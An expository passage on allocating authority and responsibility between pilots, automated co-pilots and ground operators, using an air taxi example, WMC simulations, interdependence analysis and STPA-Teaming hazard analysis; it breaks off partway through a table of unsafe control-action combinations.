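An authority-responsibility mismatch occurs whenever an agent other than R(f) performs f. This happens every time f is performed if R(f) has no authority over it, but only when another agent acts if R(f) shares the authority. For example, if a pilot is responsible for the approach and shares authority over it with the co-pilot, there is no mismatch while the pilot flies by hand, but engaging the co-pilot creates one.

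This notation treats authority as a right, whereas *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2015) defines it as a requirement to carry out a task. When A(f) has several members, a right lets all of them act but requires none of them to. If the pilot and the co-pilot may both switch off a faulty sensor, each might leave it to the other. A designer who gives several agents the same right therefore also has to specify who acts by default.

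*Analysis and Synthesis of Allocations of Authority and Responsibility* (Bhattacharyya, 2016) adds capability to authority and responsibility, and treats all three as mappings from agents to actions. One example has two agents and three actions. Only agent 1 can perform action 1, only agent 2 can perform action 3, and either can perform action 2. If each action has one authorised agent, and that agent must be capable of performing it, there are two possible allocations (1 × 2 × 1). Ignoring capability would give eight (2 × 2 × 2). Capability can also vary with circumstances, since an agent that lacks information may be unable to perform an action it can normally perform.

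A pilot in command can delegate authority to a machine and take it back, but can't delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. Under FAA rules, the pilot is legally responsible for the outcome of the flight, even when flying remotely and however much automation is in use. Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, made this point in a talk reported in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026).

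If machines can't be responsible, every function a machine performs creates a mismatch between authority and responsibility. Designers could remove all the mismatches only by giving the machine no authority. They may want to keep some, because, as Bhattacharyya notes, a mismatch can be a deliberate safety measure that gives one agent a reason to check another's work.

### The air taxi's table

The table below shows one possible allocation for the air taxi. The onboard pilot is in command and is therefore responsible for all three functions.

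| Function f | A(f): who may perform it | R(f): who answers for it | Who can assist | What the pilot must monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the landing site | Ground operator | Pilot | Co-pilot, pilot | Whether the pad is clear and within battery range |
| Fly the approach | Pilot, co-pilot | Pilot | Ground operator | The flight path, while the co-pilot is flying |
| Switch off a faulty position sensor | Co-pilot | Pilot | Pilot, ground operator | Whether the co-pilot has identified the right sensor |

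This settles the dispute that arises when the sensors disagree thirty seconds before touchdown. The co-pilot may switch off the sensor it suspects, and the ground operator may change the pad. The pilot is responsible for both decisions but can't prevent either. Few pilots would accept this arrangement if they saw it in a table, but a job description that made the pilot "responsible for the flight" and the co-pilot "responsible for sensor management" might not reveal the problem.

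The right to overrule someone can have its own row. If the designer adds the function "cancel a sensor disconnection" and makes the pilot the only member of A(f), the pilot gains a veto. The designer can also add "take over the approach from the co-pilot" and "hand the approach to the co-pilot". Rows like these let the table include the second layer of authority, the right to change who does the work.

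### The time and information that monitoring needs

When one agent has authority for a function and another is responsible for its outcome, the responsible agent has extra work. According to Ijtsma and colleagues, that agent has to get information about the outcome, monitor the agent doing the task, and perhaps intervene. A table that lists only authority omits this work, so it can make an arrangement look easier than it is.

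Bhattacharyya gives several reasons why monitoring another agent is demanding. Nobody knows in advance when that agent will fail, so the monitoring has to be continuous, at least at some level. The monitor also needs the same information as the agent doing the task, or its equivalent. Deciding whether to intervene may be difficult, and there may be little time to decide.

In the air taxi, the pilot needs the battery range from the co-pilot and the list of free pads from the ground operator to check the landing site. To check a sensor disconnection, the pilot needs to see both readings before the co-pilot acts, and to know which sensor it has flagged as possibly faulty. Each mismatch therefore creates requirements for the displays and radio link as well as for the pilot.

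The pilot can run out of time even if the total workload looks reasonable. Suppose that in the last minute of the approach, the pilot checks the co-pilot's flying for two seconds in every five, which takes 24 seconds. Checking a change of landing site takes 15 seconds, and checking a sensor disconnection takes 10. The total is 49 seconds, which fits into the minute. But if the ground operator changes the landing site and the sensors disagree with only 30 seconds left, the pilot needs 12 + 15 + 10 = 37 seconds, which is 7 more than remain.

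This is why Bhattacharyya requires each agent's tasks to be manageable at every moment, not just on average. Workload also has a lower limit, because people with too little to do get bored and lose track of the task.

The designer could let the co-pilot recommend a disconnection but give only the pilot authority to carry it out. This removes the mismatch but saves no time, because the pilot still has to check the readings and now has to operate the switch too. Forbidding the ground operator to change the pad during the last minute would help more, because the pilot would then need 22 of the last 30 seconds.

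A machine could also be easier to monitor. Pritchett wants automation to report what it is doing and why, detect when it is reaching its limits, and request help. She said most automation can't do this, so the supervisor has to wait for something to go wrong. With such reports, the air taxi's pilot would know when to look at the sensors.

### Interdependence analysis

The "who can assist" column in the air taxi's table doesn't show what help an agent can give, or whether the function would fail without that help. Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed a method for working this out, called interdependence analysis, as part of coactive design, an approach to designing human-machine teams.

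The analyst first breaks each function into smaller steps and lists the abilities that each step requires. They then consider each agent in turn as the performer, with the others as possible supporters. Both ratings have four values:

| As the performer, the agent | As a supporter, the agent |
| --- | --- |
| Can do the whole step | Could make the work more efficient |
| Can do it all, but not with complete reliability | Could make it more reliable |
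| Can contribute but needs help | Must help, or the step will fail |
| Can't do it | Can't help |

Next, the analyst works out what the agents need in order to work together. They may have to observe each other's state and progress, predict what the others will do, and direct each other, for example with orders, warnings or suggestions. If a supporter can't observe the performer, it can't in practice give the help it was assigned.

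A simplified analysis of switching off the air taxi's faulty sensor might look like this.

| Step | Who can perform it | Who can support it | What the pilot must be able to observe | How the pilot must be able to direct it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice that the sensors disagree | Co-pilot, reliably | Ground operator, after a delay | Both readings | By asking for a comparison |
| Work out which sensor is wrong | Co-pilot, but not always correctly | Pilot, by looking at the pad | Which sensor the co-pilot suspects, and why | By correcting the diagnosis |
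| Disconnect the sensor | Co-pilot, reliably | No one | That a disconnection is about to happen | By delaying or cancelling it |

The pilot's help is most valuable in the second step, because the pilot can see the pad and the co-pilot may be wrong. But the pilot can help only if the co-pilot shows its diagnosis and accepts a correction before it acts. The original table listed that the pilot "can assist" but omitted this requirement.

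Interdependence analysis, like the Fitts list, mostly concerns ability. A designer still has to decide whether the co-pilot must obey the pilot's correction, so the analysis supplements A(f) and R(f) but doesn't replace them.

Drake (2022) describes a US Marine Corps project that applied the method to a team much like the air taxi's. The team consisted of a crewed vertical-takeoff aircraft, a drone launched from it in flight, and a ground control station. The project combined interdependence analysis with simulation to produce requirements and an architecture for the whole system.

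Roth, Sushereba and Militello also recommend using several methods together, and found that most published function allocation projects had used only one. They advise designers to analyse the demands of the work, explore different ways of distributing it, examine how people and machines depend on each other in routine and unexpected conditions, and compare the resulting options. This should reveal considerations that designers would miss if they relied on the Fitts list or levels of automation.

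Responsibility often gets less attention in this research than ability and authority. *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming* (Begum and Aqlan, 2025) identified 149 papers and sorted the findings of 17 into five themes. These included trust, coordination and design frameworks such as coactive design, but not responsibility for outcomes. A designer who follows only this literature might specify A(f) carefully but not specify R(f) at all.

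### Team design patterns

An allocation table describes one moment or one phase of an operation. To show how the arrangement changes, designers can write a table for each phase. For the air taxi's sensor, the entries might be:

| Phase | A(switch off a faulty position sensor) |
| --- | --- |
| Cruise | {co-pilot} |
| Approach, until the last minute | {pilot} |
| Last minute before touchdown | No one |

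Like setting separate levels for each phase, this method leaves out the transfers of authority. The co-pilot might be halfway through a disconnection when the approach begins, and the pilot needs a way to notice the new authority to act.

Van Diggelen and colleagues developed team design patterns in 2019 to capture reusable solutions to recurring problems in teamwork between people and machines. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern as a structured template with a diagram. The template sets out how a team divides roles and coordinates, what the people and machines need to be able to do, and the advantages and disadvantages of the arrangement. A companion template, the interaction design pattern, describes how the roles work over time in a particular situation, including when authority moves.

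In van Tuijn and colleagues' diagrams, a solid line shows a leading role with authority to act, and a dashed line shows support or a less important flow of information. The relative sizes of the human and machine icons roughly show how much authority each has. Someone who has never seen a levels-of-automation scale could probably understand the diagrams, which is useful when officers, engineers and policymakers have to agree on a design.

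Van Tuijn and colleagues use the example of a fleet of uncrewed naval boats on surveillance. They began with two patterns. In one, the automation proposes tasks and the operator selects one. In the other, the operator sets goals, and the automation generates and carries out its own tasks. They built an interface for each, and two naval experts worked through a scenario that rose from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither pattern was clearly preferable throughout, so they combined the two in a third, which two other experts evaluated.

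In the combined pattern, the automation gathers and interprets information and ranks the possible actions, but the operator can see the unfiltered data and add other actions. The automation may carry out routine manoeuvres by itself but needs the operator's approval for safety-critical actions.

The detailed interaction pattern weakens this last rule. Under "human-approved execution", the automation acts after the operator approves *or* after a visible countdown runs out, so the operator in effect has a timed veto. In the notation used here, A(decide on a safety-critical action) would be {operator} if approval were required, but the countdown makes it {operator, automation}. The label hides this difference, as role names often do, but it's easy to find because the pattern spells out the steps.

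The interaction pattern also lets designers lock critical tasks before a mission so that nobody can switch them to autonomous execution during the mission. This is a good way to prevent unwanted transfers of authority. Van Tuijn and colleagues warn that several modes may still confuse operators about who is in control.

The evidence for the combined pattern is slight. Four experts can point out problems and suggest improvements, but they can't show that operators will make better decisions with it. Van Tuijn and colleagues list the interaction pattern's status as "concept". For now, these patterns are more useful for describing an arrangement precisely than for proving that it works.

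### Running an allocation as a simulation

With three functions, a designer can find the monitoring tasks by reading the table. In a larger operation, the amount of monitoring depends on how often each function occurs and what else is happening at the time. Pritchett's research group studies this with Work Models that Compute (WMC), an open-source simulation program.

1. The modellers break the operation into actions, each of which one agent can perform at one point in time.
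2. They give each action an authorised agent and a responsible agent.
3. As the simulation runs, the program detects each mismatch and adds a monitoring action for the responsible agent.
4. The program logs the time of every action, and every occasion when an agent needs information that another agent has set.

Because the model of the work is separate from the models of the agents, researchers can move an action from a pilot to a controller without rebuilding the rest of the simulation. IJtsma, Hoekstra and colleagues used this kind of simulation in *Computational assessment of different air-ground function allocations* to compare allocations before there was a prototype or any experiment with people, when changes are much cheaper.

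Ijtsma and colleagues used WMC to simulate three aircraft arriving at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. One came from the west and two from the east, and the two streams merged before landing. In some runs, the western crew asked for priority, for instance because they were carrying a patient, and the other aircraft had to make way. The four agents in the simulation were the three flight crews and one air traffic controller.

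The study divided the work into eight groups of functions, such as speed control and the management of unusual situations. In the five allocations of authority, the crews had authority over none, three, four, five or all eight groups, and the controller had authority over the rest. Responsibility had the same five options, so there were 25 combinations. The table below shows how many groups had a mismatch in each combination.

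| Groups the crews had authority over | Crews responsible for 0 | For 3 | For 4 | For 5 | For 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Only five of the 25 combinations had no mismatch. In the bottom left corner, the crews did everything while the controller was responsible for all of it. The counts don't measure the amount of monitoring, because some functions involve many more actions than others.

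As expected, giving the crews more authority increased their tasks and reduced the controller's. But the total demand on each agent, including monitoring, depended more on responsibility than on authority. An agent who hands over a function but remains responsible for it has to monitor the function instead of performing it. An automated assistant may therefore save a controller less effort than the change in authority suggests.

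The timing of the work also varied. In one combination, the crews controlled their own speed but the controller was responsible for it. The controller's tasks peaked between 350 and 480 seconds into the simulation, and heavy monitoring came in three bursts, starting at about 100, 180 and 480 seconds. An average over the whole run would have hidden these bursts.

The tasks themselves required the most information transfer when authority was divided about equally between air and ground, because each side depended on decisions made by the other. An agent with authority over everything had less need to ask for information. The information needed for monitoring depended instead on the mismatches. Even with every mismatch removed, a team could therefore still spend much of its time exchanging messages.

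Bhattacharyya also works backwards from the desired result to an allocation. The method represents actions as points in a network and links those that share information, weighting each link by the amount shared. An algorithm then divides the network into an air group and a ground group so that as little information as possible crosses between them. Designers fix the allocation of responsibility first and can limit each side's workload. The network includes monitoring actions, so an allocation can't look efficient just because the checks it creates were left out.

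### One degraded battery in a delivery fleet

The Schiphol study counted monitoring tasks but assumed that agents performed them perfectly. Neogi and colleagues describe a later study by Pritchett's group that examined whether monitoring would detect a problem. It used WMC to simulate a day of cookie deliveries in which five small electric drones flew 30 missions totalling 60 flights.

One drone had a degraded battery. If no one noticed, it would eventually take off without enough energy to complete its flight. The researchers varied which team members had which information and when the monitoring took place. They compared three forms of monitoring (basic, full and extended) and measured how much work and information each required. The model could also represent teams that differed in the number of agents, their abilities, and how authority and responsibility were allocated.

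No form of monitoring was perfect. Accuracy in detecting the degraded battery varied significantly with how information was distributed and when the checks took place. Monitoring also increased the agents' workload and the amount of information they had to exchange.

When the signs of a fault are unclear, a monitor sensitive enough to detect every real problem will also raise false alarms. If five drones share 60 flights a day equally and one has a degraded battery, 48 of the flights use healthy batteries. A monitor that raised a false alarm on 5 per cent of those would produce two or three unnecessary alarms a day. Making it less sensitive would reduce them, but it might then miss the degraded battery.

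Who has which information, and when, could matter. Suppose the remote operator knows how much charge a drone has, but only the dispatcher knows how much energy the next route needs. Neither can tell that the drone will run short. If the operator receives the route's energy requirement after take-off, the operator has both figures, but too late to prevent the flight.

The standard a monitor used also mattered. A monitor can check whether the operation will meet its objective, such as completing the delivery, or whether every part of the process follows an idealised model. These checks can disagree, since a battery that drains faster than the model predicts may still have enough energy for a short flight.

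Neogi and colleagues report no detection rates, so we can't tell how often the best arrangement missed the battery fault. The study also covered only one kind of fault in one simulated operation. It is still good evidence against assuming that a responsible agent will notice a problem just because its job includes monitoring.

Agents may also skip the monitoring altogether. When workload rises, they may delay a check until it is too late to be useful. Delaying a delivery has immediate consequences, but a missed check usually goes unnoticed if nothing is wrong. Airline crews guard against this with crew resource management, a set of teamwork practices that explicitly requires monitoring. Neogi and colleagues suggest that new kinds of operation might need something similar. Agents would also have to be able to interrupt each other when an action can't wait.

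A designer of the air taxi could require the co-pilot to wait for the pilot to confirm the sensor readings before disconnecting a sensor. This would make a missed check visible, because the sensor would stay connected. It would also change A(f), since the co-pilot could no longer act alone.

### Missing functions and perfect agents

A table can reveal a mismatch only for the functions it lists. The air taxi's table doesn't list switching a sensor back on. If the co-pilot disconnects the wrong sensor, nobody has the authority to switch it back on, but neither the table nor a simulation based on it would show a problem. Neogi and colleagues describe the same weakness in safety analyses that rely on a model of the design. If the model omits a safety-critical scenario, engineers can't trust the results as evidence of safety.

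Designers can reduce this risk by asking, for every function, how someone would reverse it and what would happen if nobody performed it. Breaking functions into steps, as in interdependence analysis, may uncover other functions. Neither method guarantees a complete list, and a very long list is harder to keep consistent as the design changes.

The other main limitation is how the simulation represents people. Ijtsma and colleagues deliberately made their simulated agents perfect, so they acted immediately and without errors. The responsible agent monitored each action instantly. These monitoring actions were placeholders that recorded that checking required time and information, but did not represent how a person would do it.

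This simplification is useful because if even perfect agents have too much to do, the problem lies in the allocation, and better training is unlikely to solve it. But an allocation that perfect agents can manage may still overload real ones. In the earlier example, the pilot needed 22 of the last 30 seconds for six checks of the flight path and one check of the sensors. If the pilot also takes a second to refocus for each check, the total rises to 29 seconds, and a moment's hesitation would be enough to make the pilot miss something.

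WMC can represent less predictable behaviour. In *Two Tools for Analyzing Coordination Problems To Design for Distributed Work*, Paladugu, Post and Ijtsma (2025) used it to study how uncertainty about what autonomous systems will do makes it harder for a team to synchronise its actions, and simulated different strategies for responding to it. Such work makes the simulations more realistic, but their results still depend on the behaviour the modellers chose to include, and only trials with trained people can show whether that behaviour is modelled accurately.

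Pritchett has also argued that designers need to coordinate the roles of people and machines explicitly, and that dividing them up function by function isn't enough. This is a fair criticism of the table, but less so of her group's simulations, which record when one agent depends on another's information. The air taxi's ground operator has authority over the choice of landing pad but not over flying the approach. If she changes the pad, though, she also changes the approach that the co-pilot is flying. To represent this, designers need a model of how each agent's commands and information reach the others.

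## Modelling the team as a set of interacting controllers

A control structure is a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. It includes the connections between agents that an allocation table omits. Safety engineers draw control structures for System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis that treats accidents as failures of control rather than only failures of parts.

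### The control loop

The smallest control structure is a loop between a controller and a process. The controller can be a person, a machine or an organisation. It sends control actions to the process and gets feedback about their effects. While the air taxi's co-pilot flies the approach, the co-pilot is the controller and the aircraft is the process. Changes in thrust are control actions, and readings of height, speed and position are feedback.

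A controller has no direct access to the true state of the process, so it relies on a process model, its current picture of the process. Thomas (2018) labels this picture "beliefs" in a diagram of the loop. The controller then uses its decision rules, or control algorithm, to choose an action based on the process model. If the co-pilot's process model puts the aircraft ten metres to the left of its true position, the co-pilot will steer it to the wrong place even if the decision rules are perfect.

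Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook for STPA users, describe how an error of this kind destroyed the Mars Polar Lander. The software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through very sensitive sensors on the landing legs. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal, but the software requirements didn't mention it. Although no part had broken, the software registered a landing and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the surface.

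Older methods of hazard analysis divide a system into components, estimate how likely each one is to fail, and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas argue that this works only if components behave the same way alone as they do in the system. People often behave differently in a team, so an analyst can't study a pilot alone and add the co-pilot later.

STPA has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
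2. Draw the control structure.
3. Find control actions that would be unsafe in some context.
4. Work out how each of them could happen.

*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) gives the example of an operator who approves plans for a fleet of drones. Approving a plan too late is unsafe if the plan no longer suits the mission. One possible cause is that the fleet's software revises the plan so often that the operator never finishes reviewing it. This can happen even when the operator and the software are both doing their jobs as instructed.

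Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios they did and many more, at lower cost. Leveson and Thomas teach and promote STPA, so this claim needs independent support. In 2024 the FAA published an evaluation in which specialists from several aviation bodies, including EASA and NASA, tried STPA on real systems and identified both benefits and limitations. Thomas co-wrote it, so it is only partly independent.

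### Why a hierarchy leaves out peers

Control loops can be stacked, because one controller can be part of the process that another controls. For example, air traffic controllers instruct flight crews, who control their aircraft. In the usual diagram, commands go down and feedback goes up. The higher controller's job is to enforce limits that the lower ones wouldn't keep by themselves. Leveson and Thomas point out that if every airline chose its own times and routes, too many aircraft might try to land at Chicago or Heathrow at 5 pm.

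A hierarchy can include several sources of commands. MIT's list of STPA research summarises a 2025 thesis by Wataru Suzuki on plans to partly automate the trains on the Tokaido Shinkansen, a Japanese high-speed line. Suzuki found that one hazard was a conflict between spoken instructions and signals, which could delay the driver's response even if no equipment failed. An analyst can spot this kind of conflict in a top-down diagram, where the spoken instructions and the signals are both arrows pointing at the driver.

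Relationships between peers are harder to draw. Suppose an analyst puts the air taxi's pilot and co-pilot side by side, each with a loop to the aircraft. The pilot tells the co-pilot, "There's a bird on the pad." The diagram's arrows represent either commands or feedback from a controlled process, and this message is neither. The analyst could put the pilot above the co-pilot to complete the diagram, but would then be analysing a supervisor and a subordinate. That analysis might cover bad orders thoroughly but miss the possibility that each thinks the other is dealing with the bird.

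STPA is based on the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which recognises poor coordination between controllers as a cause of accidents. Kopeikin and colleagues argue that STAMP doesn't fully define the more complex ways in which controllers work together, leaving analysts with little guidance on what to look for. To fill this gap, they propose a list of seven dimensions that describe how controllers are connected and a list of nine dynamics, which are things that can happen between them.

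### Seven dimensions of an interaction

The table gives the dimensions and their values. The explanations in the last column are interpretations.

| Dimension | Values | What it describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Types of controller | Human-human, human-machine, machine-machine | Who is interacting |
| Hierarchy | Supervisory, peer, mix | Whether one controller commands another |
| Intent | Cooperative, mixed motives, adversarial | Whether their goals agree |
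| Connectivity | Global, local, disconnected | Whether each controller can reach all the others, only some, or none |
| Information exchange | Active (messages), passive (observation), none (prediction) | How each finds out what the others are doing |
| Roles and responsibilities | Prescribed, dynamic, ad hoc | Whether roles are set in advance, change during the work, or are improvised |
| Developmental origins | Co-designed, meet in the field | Whether designers planned for these controllers to work together |

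Six dimensions with three values and one with two give 3⁶ × 2 = 1,458 combinations. Few designers would need most of them.

The values apply to a single interaction, not to a whole team. The air taxi has three pairs of controllers. The pilot and co-pilot can observe each other's actions through the controls and displays, whereas the ground operator depends on messages. A team of six would have 15 pairs, so analysts of larger teams may have to group similar pairs.

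Some dimensions matter even when everyone is competent. Two air taxi crews from rival companies might both want the last free landing pad. They have mixed motives, because both want to avoid a collision but each would prefer the other to wait. If their co-pilots also come from different manufacturers and meet in the field, one may use "holding" to mean hovering in place while the other uses it to mean circling.

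The dimension "roles and responsibilities" records only how fixed the roles are, not who holds them, so a designer still needs the allocation table to show who has authority over each function and who is accountable for it.

### Nine dynamics

The short definitions here are also interpretations, with invented examples from the air taxi.

*Cognitive alignment* means that the controllers' process models agree well enough for them to work together. The models don't have to be identical. The ground operator can ignore the battery temperature, but all three members need to agree on which pad the aircraft is heading for. Aligned models can still be wrong, for example if the pilot and co-pilot rely on the same drifting sensor.

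*Lateral coordination* means that controllers fit their actions together without one commanding another. For example, the crews of two air taxis approaching neighbouring pads might agree on which taxi lands first.

When controllers are *mutually closing control loops*, one supplies a part of the loop that another lacks. For example, the co-pilot might steer while the pilot watches the pad and calls out any sideways drift, which the co-pilot can't see. The loop works only with both of them. It can fail if the pilot stops talking, because the co-pilot may take the silence to mean there is no drift.

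*Shared authority* means that two or more controllers are allowed to issue the same control action to the same process. If the pilot and co-pilot are both allowed to break off a landing, either can act when the other misses a danger. But the co-pilot might start to climb just as the pilot, having seen the danger pass, pushes the aircraft back down.

In a *transfer of authority*, one controller gives another authority over a function, as when a remote operator hands a drone to a colleague. Both operators' process models have to change along with the authority.

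*Dynamic authority* means that what a controller may do changes during the operation, whether or not another controller gains or loses anything. Under a rule considered earlier, nobody may switch off a position sensor in the last minute before touchdown. When that minute begins, the co-pilot loses the authority to switch off the sensor and no one receives it, so this isn't a transfer. The co-pilot has to know when the minute starts, which depends on an estimate of the landing time that may come from a faulty sensor.

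*Dynamic hierarchy* means that the chain of command changes. Suppose the ground operator normally directs several air taxis, but a pilot who declares an emergency may give the operator instructions, such as to clear a pad. The emergency changes which of them can give orders to the other, though their rights over the aircraft's own controls may stay the same.

*Dynamic membership* means controllers join or leave the team. If the pilot falls ill, the team shrinks from three to two, and any function that only the pilot could perform has no authorised agent. If only the pilot could cancel a sensor disconnection, the team loses that veto too.

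*Dynamic connectivity* means that the links between controllers change. An air taxi passing behind a tower might lose its radio link for 12 seconds. The ground operator is still on the team and still has authority over the choice of pad, but she can't exercise it. Meanwhile, the co-pilot may be flying to a pad she has just closed.

One event can involve several of these changes at once. If the pilot falls ill while flying by hand, the team's membership changes, authority over the approach has to move to the co-pilot, and the ground operator may have to take command. Each change might be safe alone, but the co-pilot could take over the approach before the ground operator knows she is in command. An analyst who studied only the transfer to the co-pilot would miss this risk.

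### Two collision-avoidance units as peers

Kopeikin and colleagues illustrate their framework with ACAS-X, a family of airborne collision-avoidance systems meant to succeed TCAS. Their control structure for two aircraft has air traffic controllers at the top, each aircraft's flight crew and ACAS-X unit in the middle, and the aircraft at the bottom. The two ACAS-X units coordinate laterally, and neither supervises the other.

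A simplified case shows why two machines need to coordinate, even if each runs good software. Two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same height, and the unit in each must choose whether to climb or descend. The aircraft separate vertically only if one climbs and the other descends. If both units run identical software on mirror-image data, they will make the same choice every time, and the aircraft will remain at the same height as each other.

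The three values for information exchange suggest three solutions. With no exchange, each unit has to predict the other's choice, which could work if both follow a rule such as "the eastbound aircraft climbs". With passive exchange, each unit could watch the other aircraft, but an aircraft takes time to start climbing, and both units might wait. With active exchange, one unit sends a message that it has chosen to climb, and the other then chooses to descend.

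Messages don't quite solve the problem, because both units might announce a climb at the same moment. The units need a tie-break, such as giving each one a unique number and letting the lower-numbered unit's choice stand. That unit then has precedence for this decision but no general authority over the other, so the two are still peers.

On the seven dimensions, the pair's interaction is cooperative, machine-machine, and between peers with prescribed roles. Its developmental origins are less clear, because the designers planned for the units to work together but any particular pair may first interact in the air. Analysts could reasonably choose different values for this dimension, so they should record their reasons too.

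At Überlingen, the two TCAS units coordinated with each other and gave compatible advice, but the air traffic controller's instruction conflicted with it. Evidence that two machines coordinate correctly therefore supports a claim only about those machines. The safety argument also has to cover the crews and the air traffic controllers.

### The survey of 101 interactions

Kopeikin and colleagues used both lists to classify 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature. Some were in systems already in use, and others were in concepts or prototypes. They included interactions between people as well as those involving machines. The systems included formation flights, drone light shows, drone swarms, simplified controls for air taxis, and a ground station that assists an airliner's only pilot.

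All nine dynamics appeared in the sample. On average, interactions in unfielded systems had more of them than interactions in fielded ones. Kopeikin and colleagues warn that this isn't a quantitative analysis representative of all systems. The reason, according to Neogi and colleagues, is that the research team found most of the systems while reviewing the literature on teaming, where complex, team-like designs are more likely to appear.

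Despite the sampling problem, a few genuine examples are enough to show that designers are planning systems with each dynamic. The comparison between fielded and unfielded systems is much weaker, because the sample is biased and the unfielded systems are only proposals. Designers often remove complicated features before a system goes into service, so future aircraft may turn out simpler than the survey suggests.

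Neogi and colleagues conclude that the industry needs accepted ways to consider these dynamics in a safety analysis before the proposed aircraft enter service. (Neogi also co-wrote the survey.) This seems right even if the comparison is wrong, because a dynamic can be dangerous in the first aircraft that has it. But we can't judge how dangerous each dynamic is just from being able to list them, and the survey didn't measure that.

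### The air taxi as a control structure

Kopeikin and colleagues diagram the dynamics with a general control structure for several controllers that share a process. It has the usual arrows for control and feedback, plus arrows between the controllers for communication and observation. Each controller has models of the process, its collaborators, other controllers outside the team and the environment. In *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin bases an extended form of STPA on this structure.

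Models of collaborators are especially useful for questions of authority. An air-taxi co-pilot might have the correct position and landing pad but wrongly assume that the pilot has seen its warning about a sensor. This mistake can lead to an accident just as an error about height can, but the ordinary control loop has no obvious place to represent it.

The version below follows the air taxi's earlier allocation table, and also lets the pilot take over the approach from the co-pilot.

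| From | To | What passes between them | Type of link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ground operator | Co-pilot | The assigned pad | Control |
| Co-pilot | Ground operator | Position and sensor readings, after a delay | Feedback |
| Co-pilot | Aircraft | Steering, thrust, sensor disconnection | Control |
| Aircraft | Co-pilot | Readings from all sensors | Feedback |
| Pilot | Aircraft | Steering and thrust, when flying by hand | Control |
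| Aircraft | Pilot | Displays, movement, the view outside | Feedback |
| Pilot | Co-pilot | An order to hand over the approach | Control |
| Co-pilot | Pilot | A warning that it suspects a sensor | Communication |

The pilot and co-pilot have a mixed hierarchy. The pilot can order the co-pilot to hand over the approach, but has no command to stop a sensor from being disconnected. The only lateral link in the table runs from the co-pilot to the pilot, so the pilot can receive a warning about the sensor but cannot reply that the diagnosis is wrong.

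The table also has no link from the ground operator to the pilot. Suppose that thirty seconds before touchdown, the co-pilot warns the pilot of a possible sensor fault, and the ground operator then assigns a different pad. The co-pilot receives the new assignment and turns towards that pad. The pilot's process model still contains the old pad, so the turn looks like a mistake caused by the sensor fault. The pilot takes over and steers back to the old pad, where another aircraft may be about to land.

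All three acted sensibly on the information they had, and all the equipment worked. The allocation table wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it correctly lists the ground operator as the one who may change the pad and the pilot as one of the two who may fly the approach.

The designer could have the ground operator tell the pilot about the new pad as well. But the two messages might arrive a few seconds apart, and the aircraft could still start turning before the pilot knew about the change. A safer design might make the co-pilot announce the new pad and wait for the pilot to acknowledge it before turning. The designer would then have to decide what the co-pilot does if the pilot doesn't answer, since the aircraft can't wait for long and the old pad may no longer be free.

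## Finding unsafe combinations of control actions

A control structure shows which agents can command the same process, but not which sets of commands would cause an accident. Analysts look for dangerous commands in the third step of STPA, ordinarily examining one controller at a time. Kopeikin extended this step to teams in a 2024 doctoral thesis at MIT and called the result STPA-Teaming. Analysts using it look for unsafe combinations of control actions, which are sets of actions that several controllers give or withhold and that together create a hazard.

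In the air taxi example, only the co-pilot is currently allowed to switch off a position sensor, and the pilot can't prevent it. Letting the pilot switch off position sensors too could address this, but it would create a new danger. The aircraft has two position sensors, so switching off one leaves it with the other. If the pilot and co-pilot disagree about which sensor is faulty, each might switch off a different one, leaving the aircraft with none.

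### One controller at a time

Ordinary STPA recognises four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) lists them as follows, and the air-taxi examples are invented:

- The controller gives the action in the wrong context. The co-pilot switches off the accurate sensor.
- The controller doesn't give it when it is needed. The co-pilot leaves a faulty sensor on.
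- The controller gives it too early or too late. The co-pilot switches off the faulty sensor two seconds before touchdown, and the aircraft swerves to correct its position.
- The controller continues a lasting action for too long or stops it too soon. The co-pilot stops steering before the aircraft is on the pad.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) emphasises that no control action is unsafe in itself, only in a particular context. An analyst who lists "the co-pilot switches off sensor A" as unsafe therefore has to add the context, such as "when sensor A is the accurate one".

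Even this produces long lists. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025) applied STPA to air taxis in UK airspace, which involve regulators, aircraft operators, landing sites, air navigation services and pilots. The analysis yielded so many unsafe control actions and requirements that the researchers extended STPA to manage them.

A skilled analyst could find the double disconnection with ordinary STPA by writing "the pilot switches off a position sensor when the co-pilot has just switched off the other". But the four categories don't prompt analysts to consider this combination.

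Before STPA-Teaming, *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems* (2014) addressed this problem with a method that guides analysts in using the results of an ordinary analysis to look for conflicts between controllers. In its first trial, on three driver assistance systems, the method found conflicts that would have prevented them from working together on the road.

### The table of combinations

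STPA-Teaming starts from the possible combinations instead. With two controllers and two actions, each controller can give or withhold each action, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. The table below applies this to the pilot and co-pilot under the revised arrangement, in which both may fly the approach and both may switch off a position sensor. The last column is an analyst's judgement and could be longer.

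| Row | Pilot flies | Pilot switches off a sensor | Co-pilot flies | Co-pilot switches off a sensor | When this could be unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No | No | No | No | Always, as nobody is flying |
| 2 | No | No | No | Yes | Always, as nobody is flying |
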